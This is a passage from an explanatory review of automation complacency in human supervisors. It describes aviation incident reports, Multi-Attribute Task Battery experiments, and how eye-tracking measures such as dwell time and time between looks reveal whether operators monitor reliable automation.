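# Visual sampling of automated displays as evidence of complacency and missed failures

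## What is automation complacency, and why study the eyes?

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to check it less often than they should, so that they miss its failures or notice them late. The term comes from aviation, but researchers now also apply it to other work in which a person oversees a machine doing a job that people used to do by hand. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that complacency has been cited as a cause of major incidents in transport and medicine.

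Much of this supervision is visual. A pilot or an air traffic controller looks at a display from time to time to learn its state. Researchers call this visual sampling, and the sampling rate is the number of looks per unit of time. Looking matters most when the automation fails to act or warn, which is called an automation miss, because only a person who is watching can catch the failure. People who overlook an automation miss may have stopped looking at the display, and since the early 2000s researchers have recorded eye movements to test this suspicion. It arose from earlier experiments that did not measure where participants looked.

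### From incident reports to a working definition

Concern about how people supervise automation appeared early in the records of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme through which anyone in aviation could describe a hazard with some protection from disciplinary action. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to set it up in 1975, and it opened in April 1976. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, about 62% from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from air traffic control staff. They had no computer tools yet and read the reports by hand, but they concluded that growing automation in the air and on the ground had brought human problems whose potential for serious harm "may not be fully understood", and they planned further studies.

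One of their examples comes close to a pure automation miss. On May 16, 1976, the radar data processing at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have shown controllers that their display had frozen also failed, and the screens still looked normal. A controller could have noticed the failure only by looking at the screen and working out from the picture itself that it was out of date, so even a controller who looked might have missed it.

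Later authors credit the same reporting programme with the first definition of complacency, also in 1976. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) repeats that definition, in which complacent operators are pleased with themselves and may stop being vigilant because they make "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a belief (that the system is fine) and a lapse in behaviour (the loss of vigilance). An analyst who reads an incident report afterwards cannot observe any of these directly. The analyst knows that something went wrong and that the crew did not catch it in time, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to call the crew's assumption "unjustified".

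The psychologist Earl Wiener raised the difficulty in 1981, in a talk to a corporate aviation safety seminar about whether "complacency" was a useful term for air safety. He described complacency as a psychological state with a low index of suspicion, which still places the problem in the operator's mind. He also observed that nobody understood well how complacency develops or affects performance.

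The definition that most researchers now work with dates from a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It has three parts:

- A person is monitoring an automated system.
- The person monitors it less often than some standard requires.
- Performance suffers as a result, usually because the person misses a failure of the automation or responds to it late.

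This definition treats complacency as a rate of behaviour rather than a state of mind. That makes it easier to measure, because a researcher can in principle count how often somebody checks a display, whereas self-satisfaction is hard to quantify. But the definition now depends on a standard for how often somebody should check, and researchers disagree about where that standard should come from.

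Each part also needs a different kind of evidence. The experimenter establishes the first by setting up the task, and the third by scoring which failures people catch and how fast. Only the second requires measuring monitoring itself. In the experiments that established complacency in the laboratory, researchers demonstrated the first and third parts but inferred the second.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, which concerns decision aids (systems that recommend or diagnose). People who rely on an imperfect aid may follow its wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the aid did not prompt them (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

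### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Most of the early evidence comes from one program, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), which Comstock and Arnegard (1992) described in a NASA technical memorandum. It simulates a much simplified cockpit on a desktop computer and logs a person's performance on several tasks at once. The experimenter can also pause it and ask the person to rate how heavy the workload feels.

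The standard battery has four tasks, which Vogl et al. (2024) list as system monitoring, communications, tracking and resource management. The classic complacency experiments left out the communications task and used the other three:

- In the tracking task, the person uses a joystick to hold a drifting target near the centre of a window. It needs almost constant attention, since the target wanders off as soon as the person lets go.
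- In the resource management task, usually presented as fuel management, the person switches pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks near a required level.
- In the system monitoring task, the person watches a set of gauges and responds when one of them gives an abnormal reading.

Experimenters usually automate the system monitoring task. The computer detects abnormal readings, and the person has to catch the ones it misses while still doing the tracking and fuel management by hand.

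The arrangement suits the study of complacency because all three tasks are visual and sit in different parts of one screen, so participants must look away from the tracking task to check the gauges. Those who trust the automation can check less often and spend the time on the other tasks. The battery is also cheap and easy to learn, and researchers can run it on people with no flying experience. Unlike pilots in a cockpit, though, participants risk nothing by missing a gauge.

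### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a simulation of this kind to study how the reliability of automation affects the people who monitor it. Reliability here means the percentage of malfunctions that the automated monitoring routine detected. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked the target and managed the fuel themselves while the routine monitored the gauges, and they also had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed.

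The experimenters set the automation's reliability either high (about 88%) or low (about 56%). It stayed at one level throughout for some participants and switched between the two every 10 minutes for the others.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared only after about 20 minutes with the automation, which suggests that people adjusted to the behaviour they saw rather than simply arriving with a fixed attitude towards computers.

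The comparison is between steady and changing automation, rather than between reliable and unreliable automation. Over equal periods at each level, the variable routine would have caught about 72% of malfunctions, midway between the two constant levels, so the people who did well were not simply those with the worst system. The detection scores fit two plausible explanations. A steady routine may let a person settle on a view of it and stop checking, while a routine whose performance keeps shifting does not. Alternatively, the run of failures in each low-reliability period may have drawn attention back to the gauges.

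Parasuraman and colleagues then removed the competing tasks. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected nearly all the failures, and the reliability of the automation made no difference. This result makes it unlikely that participants missed failures when multitasking because the abnormal readings were too faint to see or because they had not understood what to do. Presumably they had too little attention to spare for the gauges, since most of it seems to have gone to the tasks that were not automated.

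The paper presented the result as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Merritt and colleagues later described an experiment in which people caught more failures as reliability fell, but even with quite unreliable automation they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand. If that holds generally, automating a task lowers detection somewhat even when the automation's unreliability gives people good reason to monitor it.

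### A single failure

An obvious objection to using these experiments as a guide to real cockpits is that the automation was too unreliable. A routine that detects 88% of malfunctions misses about one in eight, and no airline would accept such a system. The frequent failures should have kept participants more alert than a pilot whose equipment has worked for years, but they also gave participants many chances to miss one.

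In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic case in which the automation failed only once in a session. About half of the multitasking participants noticed the failure, which was the only event that required their supervision.

This kind of score is coarse because each person contributes a single hit or miss, and chance plays a large part in whether they are looking at the right moment. Even someone who checks the gauges at sensible intervals can miss the failure through bad luck. But the single-failure design cleanly divides participants into those who noticed the failure and those who did not. A researcher who also knew where each participant had been looking could compare the two groups directly, which later became a standard comparison in eye-tracking work.

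### An earlier experiment that found little

Four years before the 1993 experiment, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) of the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute looked for the same effect in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* and largely failed to find it. They were interested in the FAA's plans for computer aids that would alert controllers to possible conflicts between aircraft. They expected that people with such an aid would come to depend on it and search less for themselves, and that the harm would grow over a long session.

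Forty students without air traffic control experience each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, eight on each, and a small block of text beside each aircraft showed its identity, altitude and speed. Participants had to report when three Xs replaced an altitude reading, which was easy to see. They also had to report when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. This was much harder to see because they had to compare the numbers in one block with those in the others. Each event lasted up to 90 seconds.

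Half of the students had a computer aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. There were 24 such pairs in the two hours, and the aid missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Its reliability was about 92%, slightly above the high level in the 1993 experiment. The other half had no aid and searched for every pair themselves.

The aid missed two conflicts for each of the 20 students who used it, and they detected 35 of these 40. The students without the aid detected 36 of the same 40. Every undetected conflict in either group fell in the last half-hour, so all the aided students had detected the first conflict that the aid missed.

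The aided students were slower, however, to find the first missed conflict. They took 28.2 seconds on average, against 14.1 seconds for the unaided students, a statistically significant difference. For the last conflict the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was not significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down, as people usually do after two hours of searching. Because the modern definition of complacency treats late detection as a harm, the delay on the first failure looks like a modest case of it, although people often remember the experiment as a null result. The aided students' times also varied widely, and only some of the students were very slow. The first failure may have taught the aided students to search harder, but a single later failure is too little evidence to show it.

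Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their instructions explained the result. They had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that backing it up was an important part of the job. Students in their laboratory tended to take such instructions seriously, and both groups rated their effort and attentiveness about equally. Thackray and Touchstone thought complacency might not be a significant problem over relatively short periods, and said that answering the question for real systems with very low failure rates might require lengthy field studies.

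Another possible explanation, suggested by the later MATB results, is that these students had no competing task. The Xs and the conflicts appeared in the same blocks of text on the same screen, so a student with the aid gained nothing by looking elsewhere. In that respect the 1989 experiment resembles the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues found near-perfect detection. The two set-ups differ in too many other ways (the display, the instructions, the number of failures) for the comparison to be conclusive, but Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded from the wider literature that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

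### What the scores left out

Throughout this work, the explanation for missed failures is that people with other things to do shift their attention away from the automated task. Yet in the experiments described here, the researchers recorded only button presses and response times, so they inferred from the missed failures that people had been paying less attention.

Thackray and Touchstone came nearest to an independent check. They used the time students took to notice the three Xs as a rough index of how actively the students were scanning the screen. That time did not rise over the two hours or differ between the groups, which they took as a sign that scanning had stayed constant. The measure is ingenious but limited, because the Xs stood out at a glance, whereas students had to compare altitudes to notice a conflict. A student could have kept glancing at every block of text and found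 all the Xs promptly, but stopped comparing altitudes.

Merritt and colleagues point out that inferring attention from missed failures is also circular. If a missed failure is the evidence that somebody was complacent, complacency cannot explain why they missed it. The inference can also be wrong, because somebody who hardly ever checks the gauges scores as vigilant if they glance at them at the right moment, while a conscientious checker who has just looked away may score as complacent.

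Even when reduced attention is the correct explanation for a missed failure, it can take several forms. A participant in the MATB who misses an abnormal gauge reading may not have looked at the gauge while the reading was abnormal. She may have looked at it while thinking about the fuel tanks and not registered the reading. Or she may have noticed the problem and waited for the automation to deal with it until it was too late to respond. All three produce the same entry in the data file, but they need different remedies. A display that draws the eye to the gauge might help if she never looked, but it would do little if she saw the problem and waited.

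Eye tracking seemed able to separate at least some of these cases. By recording where people looked before and during a failure, researchers could check whether those who missed it had looked at the gauges less. They could also count looks at the gauges without waiting for a failure.

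## How is gaze turned into a measure of monitoring?

An eye tracker records gaze positions and times, but not when one look ends and the next begins, or which positions fall on a gauge. Researchers have to decide both before they can report how often somebody checked a display, and two teams that decide differently can draw different conclusions from the same recording.

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) used a typical arrangement in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*. Forty students performed three MATB tasks at once in two 20-minute blocks, with an alarm light to help them monitor the gauges. Each student rested their chin on a support 80 cm from the screen while a tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second, or up to 300,000 times per block. The researchers reduced each student's recordings from a block to three figures, one for the share of time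 spent looking at each task's window.

### From gaze positions to looks

Most trackers film the eyes, and software works out where the person is looking. Eyes differ, so each participant first looks at a series of targets in known positions and the software adjusts to that person, a step called calibration. The remaining error is the angle between the true direction of gaze and the recorded one. *Eye-tracking biomarkers of clinical expertise in ECG interpretation*, a study of how people read heart traces, used nine targets. It accepted a calibration only if the average error was below 0.5° and no single target was off by more than 1°, and it excluded anyone who failed three times. At the viewing distance Sato and colleagues used, 1° is about 1.4 cm on the screen.

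The next step is to find the fixations, which are the pauses between the eyes' quick jumps, or saccades. People take in detail mainly during these pauses. Software usually labels a stretch of gaze a fixation if its speed stays below some threshold for long enough. The heart-trace study set the threshold at 30° per second and the minimum duration at 60 milliseconds. Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher, in *Considerations When Calculating Percent Road Centre from Eye Movement Data*, used 125° per second and 100 milliseconds for drivers on real roads. Neither choice is wrong, but changing such settings can change the results, so *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, a methods guide, urges researchers to report them.

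The researcher then draws the areas of interest and assigns each fixation to one of them. Consecutive fixations in the same area form a dwell, which lasts until the gaze leaves. Suppose somebody fixates on the first gauge of a panel, then on the third, then on the first again. These fixations count as one dwell if the whole panel is a single area, but as three if each gauge has its own area.

Driving researchers usually call a dwell a glance. ISO 15007, the international standard for measuring drivers' gaze, distinguishes a glance from a fixation in much the same way. But *Eye tracking use in researching driver distraction*, a review, found that some studies count glances and others count fixations, so a reader comparing the "number of looks" in two papers should check which one each team counted.

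### What researchers count

Six measures cover most of what researchers report about monitoring.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in the area | How many times the eyes paused there, which may be several times in one look |
| Sampling rate | Number of dwells ÷ observation time | How often the person looked |
| Mean dwell duration | Total dwell time ÷ number of dwells | How long a look lasted on average |
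| Percent dwell time | 100 × total dwell time ÷ observation time | How much of the time went to the area |
| Time between looks | Start of a dwell − end of the previous dwell | How long the person went without looking |
| Time to first fixation after a failure | Start of the first fixation in the area − start of the failure | How soon the person looked once there was something to find |

Percent dwell time is among the most common of these measures. It is easy to average over a group, and it shows how people divided their time between tasks. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, a recent study of chatbot layouts, traces the use of such proportions to early research by Fitts and colleagues on how people scan instruments.

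Percent dwell time also combines two behaviours, because it equals the sampling rate multiplied by the mean dwell duration (times 100). A fall may mean fewer looks or shorter ones. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, mention evidence that skilled pilots make shorter fixations, perhaps because they extract information more efficiently. If a pilot learned to read an instrument in half the time and checked it just as often, percent dwell time would halve, but that would not be good evidence of complacency.

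Researchers do not always distinguish dwell time from fixation frequency. Sato and colleagues measured percent dwell time but described the students as making "more frequent fixations" on a task when its share of dwell time rose. The students may have looked more often, but percent dwell time alone cannot show this.

A different weakness of mean dwell duration and time to first fixation is that neither has a value for someone who never looked. *The area-of-interest problem in eyetracking research* notes that total dwell time can be zero but mean dwell duration cannot. Similarly, if four people look at a failed gauge within 5 seconds and six never look, the average time to first fixation is under 5 seconds, and the group seems alert. Careful researchers report how many people never looked, or use statistical methods that allow for them. They also have to decide how to treat people who were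 already looking at the gauge when it failed.

The time between looks is the measure most relevant to concerns about complacency. Mumaw and Billman call it "neglect latency" and link it to accidents in which pilots concentrated on a few displays and missed an important change on another. They add that how often pilots should look depends on the phase of flight, since they need to look more often when a reading is changing quickly.

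### Two operators with the same percentage

An invented example shows how much percent dwell time can leave out. Two operators each spend 10% of their time looking at a panel. Operator A looks for 1 second every 10 seconds, and operator B looks for 5 seconds every 50 seconds. A fault appears at a random moment, stays visible for 10 seconds and then disappears. In this example, anyone who looks while the fault is visible notices it.

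A's gaps between looks last 9 seconds, so A always catches a 10-second fault. B's gaps last 45 seconds, and B misses the fault if it starts in the first 35 seconds of a gap. B looks and then looks away in a 50-second cycle, so B misses the fault 35 times in 50, or 70% of the time.

In general, if each look lasts *D* seconds, each gap lasts *G* seconds and the fault stays visible for *F* seconds, the chance of missing it is (*G* − *F*) ÷ (*G* + *D*), or zero if the gap is shorter than the fault. Even if the fault never disappeared, A would first look at it after about 4 seconds on average and B after about 20.

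People do not look at fixed intervals, so A is more likely to miss a fault than a fixed 9-second gap would imply. If the gaps varied at random around the same averages (an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones occasional), A would miss about 30% of the faults and B about 72%. A's gaps would still average 9 seconds, but some would be much longer. To judge whether somebody could have missed a fault, a researcher therefore needs the spread of the gaps as well as their average, and in particular how much of the session fell in gaps longer than the fault would last.

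### Measures for driving

In driving research, the main area of interest is the road, and the simplest measure is the share of gaze on it. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated driving, calculated this share by dividing the time drivers fixated on the road by their total fixation time.

Percent road centre is the share of fixation data that falls inside a circle around the direction in which the driver looks most often. Ahlstrom and colleagues calculated it for seven people who each drove an instrumented car for about a month. Their software found this direction for each trip and drew a circle with a radius of 8° around it. The researchers recalculated the percentage every second, using roughly the previous four seconds of driving.

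They also calculated the measure from all gaze positions, without first identifying fixations. The two versions were closely correlated (0.95), but the average was 44% with all gaze and 36% with fixations only. For one driver the figures were 36% and 22%. The choice may hardly matter within a single study, but it matters a good deal when someone applies a threshold from one study, such as "below 40% is distracted", to data from another.

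Centring the circle on the driver's most frequent gaze direction means the researcher does not have to define where the road is. This works when people are steering and have to look ahead, but it is riskier when the car steers. If a driver spent most of a trip looking at a screen beside the wheel, the circle could shift towards the screen, and the driver would then seem to be watching the road. Setting the circle from a stretch of manual driving would avoid this.

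As with the two operators, neither share shows whether a driver looked away in many short glances or a few long ones. Researchers therefore also report long off-road glances, often those of more than 2 seconds. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* measured off-road glances in the 30 seconds before the car asked the driver to take over, and in a matching 30 seconds of manual driving. It counted the full length of any glance that crossed the start or end of a period. Cutting these glances off at the edges would have shortened the longest ones most. The percentage of long glances does not distinguish a 3-second glance from a 25-second one, so the paper also plotted the whole distribution of glance lengths.

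### Where to draw the areas

Sato and colleagues drew one area around each task. The system monitoring area therefore contained both the four gauges and the alarm light above them, which turned from green to red when the automation detected a problem. A student who watched the light and ignored the gauges could have had the same percent dwell time as a student who did the opposite. For a study of how people divide attention between tasks, this is reasonable. For a study of complacency it would be a serious gap, because in an automation miss the light stays green and only the gauges show the fault. (Their experiment had no automation misses, though 12 of the 40 alarms in each block were false.)

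Separate areas for the automation's output and the raw information would tell the two students apart. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of AI-assisted X-ray reading, used one area for the X-ray and another for the AI system's recommendation to measure whether people checked the image or only read the advice.

The result can also depend on whether gaze is measured on the whole panel or only on the failed gauge. Somebody who spends 10% of the time on a panel of four gauges spends 2.5% on each if they divide it equally, but somebody who favours the first two may never look at the fourth while it is failing. Analysts who measure gaze on the whole panel would count this person as having looked at the failure and missed it, while those who measure it on the failed gauge would find that the person did not look.

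In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) argue that an area of interest is one way of turning a hypothesis into something measurable, and that other ways may lead to different conclusions. They imagine two laboratories that test the same idea about how people look at faces, using the same picture but drawing the areas around the eyes and mouth differently. The laboratories could disagree even if their participants behaved identically. They also criticize many papers for describing their areas of interest too briefly for anyone to redraw them.

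They point out that the size of an area of interest matters less when objects are far apart on a mostly empty display, since few fixations land between them. The MATB's task windows are large and separate, so two researchers would probably agree on which task most looks belong to. But its gauges stand side by side, so the exact position of the borders between them could easily change the number of looks counted for each gauge.

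In a driving study, a researcher could define the area of interest as the whole windscreen or only the road centre. A driver who looks through the windscreen at a side road counts as watching the traffic only under the first definition. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* that a simple rule would code a driver who looks left into an approaching left-hand bend as having their eyes off the road, even though they are looking where the road goes.

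In another of their examples, a driver who means to go straight on at a junction looks to the right, and the eyes land on a cyclist who is riding away. Coding by direction records a glance to the right, coding by target records a glance at a cyclist, and coding by purpose records a check for traffic from the right, which is probably what the driver was doing. The researchers favour coding by purpose because it also reveals checks that the driver should have made and did not. They acknowledge that an analyst has to interpret each glance by hand, and that two analysts may disagree. Direction is much easier to code automatically and reliably, even when the result is misleading.

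### Tracker error and lost data

Errors in the recorded gaze position matter most near the border of an area of interest. In the study of percent road centre, some looks at the rear-view mirror were recorded inside the road-centre circle for three of the seven drivers. For one of them, almost 10% of the gaze recorded inside the circle was actually on the mirror, and removing it lowered that driver's percent road centre by about 4 percentage points on average. Ahlstrom and colleagues thought calibration drift was the likely cause.

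Drift in the recorded gaze is a particular danger in studies of complacency, because they often look for a decline in monitoring over time. If the recorded gaze gradually shifts off the gauges during a long session, people will appear to look at them less and less even if their behaviour has not changed. Rechecking the calibration at the end of the session guards against this.

Researchers commonly draw each area of interest slightly larger than the object as a precaution. *A toolkit for wide-screen dynamic area of interest measurements* recommends a margin of 1° to 1.5°, or more if the tracker is inaccurate, but warns that wide margins take in fixations on other objects. Vehlen, Standard and Domes (2022), in *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest*, simulated gaze with different amounts of error and found that smaller areas generally led to fewer wrong classifications, provided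 the tracker was accurate enough. These recommendations conflict, and the spacing of the display probably determines which one to follow. A margin does little harm around a task window with empty space beside it. If gauges are close together, a 1° margin around one may overlap the next, and a more accurate tracker would help more than a margin.

Trackers also temporarily lose track of the eyes when people blink, turn their heads or look far down. Sato and colleagues dropped three of their 40 students because of technical problems with the tracker. Ahlstrom and colleagues excluded drivers with glasses, beards or heavy mascara from their on-road study, which must have improved the recordings but made the group less representative of drivers in general.

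Suppose that in one minute a tracker records 6 seconds of gaze on a panel and 42 seconds elsewhere, and loses track of the eyes for the other 12. This 20% loss is just within the limit used in the heart-trace study. Dividing by the full minute gives a percent dwell time of 10%, and dividing by the 48 recorded seconds gives 12.5%. The true figure could be from 10% to 30%, depending on where the person looked during the gaps. If the tracker tends to lose people when they look down at a phone, or at a panel in the corner of the screen, the error will not average out.

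It helps to know what total a gaze percentage is calculated from. In the study by Sato and colleagues, the average shares of time spent looking at the three tasks add up to between 90% and 93%. The rest presumably went to other parts of the screen, saccades, blinks and gaps in the recording.

### Seeing without looking directly

An eye tracker records only the centre of gaze, but people also see things to the side of it. A student tracking the MATB target might well notice the alarm light turn red without moving her eyes. Her percent dwell time on the light would then be zero, even though she had monitored it successfully.

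How much people can see in their peripheral vision depends on the object. Movement and changes of colour are fairly easy to notice, and Mumaw and Billman give the example of pilots noticing fast changes in airspeed or altitude. Fine detail is harder to see, especially among similar objects, which suggests that people can rarely read one small gauge in a row without looking at or near it. Hooge and colleagues stress that eye tracking cannot establish the limits of peripheral vision for a given display, so researchers have to test perception separately. Researchers also cannot simply borrow limits from older laboratory work. In *Beyond the tracked line of sight*, Bickerdt, Wendland and colleagues (2021) object that most of these limits come from people who stared at a fixed point while single objects appeared on one screen, which is quite unlike driving.

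One solution is to remove the information and see whether performance suffers. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, a review, recommends doing this by blocking parts of the visual field. Driving researchers have long used occlusion, blocking the whole view for short periods to find out when drivers can do without it. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* describes occlusion and eye tracking as complementary, since eye tracking shows what drivers looked at and occlusion shows when they did not need to look, but only a handful of studies have combined them.

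People can notice some failures in their peripheral vision, so not looking at a display doesn't always mean that they missed the failure. Someone whose gaze never came near a small gauge during a failure almost certainly did not read it. But if the failure also set off a bright light or a large movement, the absence of a direct look is much weaker evidence that they missed it.

### From looking to knowing

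Mumaw and Billman wrote their paper because airline trainers had begun to rely on eye trackers as a main tool for judging how well pilots monitor. They support eye tracking but object to using it alone. To respond correctly to a change on a display, a pilot has to look at the change, become aware of it, understand it, work out what will follow and act. Gaze data are direct evidence of the first step.

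The later steps can fail even when a pilot looks in the right place. Pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and a pilot who faces a display may be listening to a complicated radio message. People also sometimes look straight at something unexpected without noticing it. Some pilots notice a setting on the display but do not know what it will make the aircraft do, and looking more would not help because they lack knowledge rather than attention.

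Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining gaze with other measures. They think the pilot's control actions may be the best single test, because a pilot who responds correctly to a change has most likely noticed and understood it. The tester can design a scenario in which an aware pilot would have to act. If the pilot doesn't act, gaze data help narrow down the reason. A pilot who didn't look probably failed at the first step, while one who did look failed at a later step. Asking pilots to say aloud what they notice, or testing what they know about the system, can narrow it further.

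These additions also have drawbacks. A tester can hide the display for a moment and ask the pilot for the current airspeed, but pilots who expect such questions have a new reason to watch the airspeed. If the tester waits until the end of the flight to ask, the pilot may have forgotten a change they noticed earlier.

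## Do people look less at a reliable automated display?

In many laboratory experiments, participants do look less at an automated display, but the automation's reliability is only one possible reason. They may have learned that the automation rarely fails, they may be busy with another task, or they may look less the longer they use the system. These causes often occur together, as they did for many participants in the 1993 experiment. To separate them, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant.

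In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker to record scanning, which the original had not done. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable automation. But the best-known result of the 1993 experiment concerns steady versus changing reliability. Testing whether people look less and less as reliability rises requires several groups whose automation differs only in how often it fails.

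### Four levels of alarm reliability

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested 65 engineering students in five groups of 13 for *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (2014). Every student did the MATB's tracking, fuel and system monitoring tasks at once, in three 10-minute blocks, and was told that the tasks were equally important. In each block, 16 gauge readings went wrong.

Four of the groups had an alarm that lit up red above the gauges when it detected a malfunction. Students still had to find the right gauge and reset it. The alarm never went off falsely, and its reliability ranged from 68.75% to 93.75% across the four groups. The fifth group had no alarm. The researchers warned the alarm groups that the alarm was imperfect but did not say how imperfect. Uncaught malfunctions disappeared after 10 seconds without any feedback, so students could learn that the alarm had missed a malfunction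 only by seeing the malfunction themselves.

The main gaze measure was relative fixation time, the time a student fixated on one task as a share of the time spent fixating on all three. The researchers recalibrated the tracker before every block, so drift is unlikely to explain changes over the session. The detection rates in the last column, except for the group without an alarm, come from Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey's earlier report of the same experiment, *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*.

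| Alarm reliability | Malfunctions left to the student in each block | Share of fixation time on the monitoring task | Share of those malfunctions the students caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 16 | Rose over the session | 73% |
| 68.75% | 5 | Rose over the session | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | Steady, at a middling level | 71% |
| 87.5% | 2 | Steady and fairly low | 58% |
| 93.75% | 1 | Steady and fairly low | 51% |

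The third column fits the idea that people look less at more reliable automation, but the statistical support is narrow. The groups differed significantly in how their looking changed over the three blocks, with an effect size (η², roughly the share of variation in the scores that goes with a factor) of 0.14. In the earlier report, Onnasch and colleagues also state that the students with the two most reliable alarms watched the gauges significantly less than the other two alarm groups. But neither report gives the result of a test comparing the groups' average time on the gauges. They do give one for the tracking task (η² = 0.15), which the students with the two most reliable alarms watched the longest.

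The number of fixations gives even less support. The share of fixations on the monitoring task rose from 30% to 34% over the session, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on the alarm's reliability. With 13 students in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Neither measure counts separate visits to the gauges, so neither is a sampling rate.

Detection rates fell as the alarm became more reliable, but the differences between the four alarm groups were not significant. Each student in the 93.75% group had only three chances in half an hour to catch a malfunction the alarm had missed, and the group's 51% detection rate was 20 malfunctions out of 39.

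### Looking without being prompted

Total looking time includes looks prompted by the alarm, which students make to find out which gauge is wrong, as well as unprompted looks. Only unprompted looks can catch a malfunction that the alarm has missed. More reliable alarms also went off more often, with 15 alarms per block in the most reliable condition and 11 in the least reliable. The extra alarms would have increased looking time for students with the most reliable alarm, hiding some of any drop in their unprompted looking.

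Onnasch and colleagues therefore analysed the periods with and without an alarm separately. Without an alarm, looking again rose in the group with the least reliable alarm and stayed level in the others. While an alarm was showing, all four groups spent less time on the gauges as the session went on, perhaps because practice made them quicker at finding the fault. These results are roughly what one would expect if the students were adjusting to the risk of a silent failure. For the monitoring task, though, the significant effects in this analysis were the effect of an alarm being present and the change in that effect over time, so the link to reliability rests on the pattern of the averages.

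The students with the 68.75% alarm ended up watching the gauges about as much as those with no alarm, even though it caught 11 of every 16 malfunctions. In an earlier experiment with simulated unmanned aircraft, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, one group had an auditory alarm that was 60% reliable because it missed events. According to Onnasch and colleagues, this group looked at the task the alarm supported more than people who had no alarm, but still did worse on it. So automating a task does not always reduce looking. People who have caught an alarm missing events may check more than they would without one.

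Both results fit a threshold that Wickens and Dixon proposed in 2007 after combining 22 studies. They estimated that automation was worse than none when its reliability fell below about 70%, give or take about 5 percentage points. Many of the experiments on competing work, described below, used automation that was exactly 70% reliable, which is close to the point where it may stop being useful.

The 68.75% group's rise in looking is harder to interpret because these students tracked the target better than any other group in the first block. Their average error was 118, against 132 to 145 in the other groups. It then grew to 127 while the other groups improved, and by the last block all five were about level. Onnasch and colleagues think the students favoured the tracking task at first, then discovered how much the alarm missed and moved their attention to the gauges. That is plausible, but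 if this group happened to contain more people who started out absorbed in tracking, some of the shift would have occurred with any alarm, because they had more attention to shift to the gauges.

The students clearly seem to have noticed how reliable their alarm was. After the second block, the four groups' average estimates of its reliability were 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%. These were in the correct order, although the two groups with the most reliable alarms rated them too low.

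### Three displays at once

If people look less at a reliable display because they know it is reliable, someone with several displays should look most at the least reliable one. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, tested something close to this with 96 participants, more than in the alarm experiment. Each person supervised three automated displays at once in a simulation of unmanned aircraft control, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%.

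If each display had the same number of events, the 70% display would produce six times as many failures as the 95% display. Participants nevertheless divided their attention about equally among all three displays throughout the experiment. They also detected failures about as well on each display.

Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as "system-wide trust", meaning that people judge a set of automated displays as a whole rather than separately. There are also simpler possible explanations. A student with one alarm has to remember only that alarm's record, whereas these participants had to remember which of three displays had failed, and how often, while they kept working. Looking at the displays in a regular order also takes less effort than deciding how often to check each one. And a person who misses many of a display's failures has a poor basis for judging its reliability.

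The result is compatible with the alarm experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. Onnasch and colleagues compared people who had different alarms, while Foroughi and colleagues compared how the same people looked at different displays. An equal split between displays doesn't show how much participants looked in total. They could have looked at all three displays less than they would have looked at three unreliable ones. Testing this would require a second group that had only unreliable displays or did the work by hand.

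Two further findings suggest that competing work is a cause. Participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high, and they overlooked automation misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. People catch misses by checking the display without being prompted, and they have less time to do this when they are busy.

### Harder work elsewhere

A series of experiments at Old Dominion University kept the automation's reliability fixed at 70% and made the tracking task harder. In the first, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), students tracked a target and monitored the gauges with the help of a warning light. According to Sato and colleagues, the students looked less at the monitoring task when tracking was harder.

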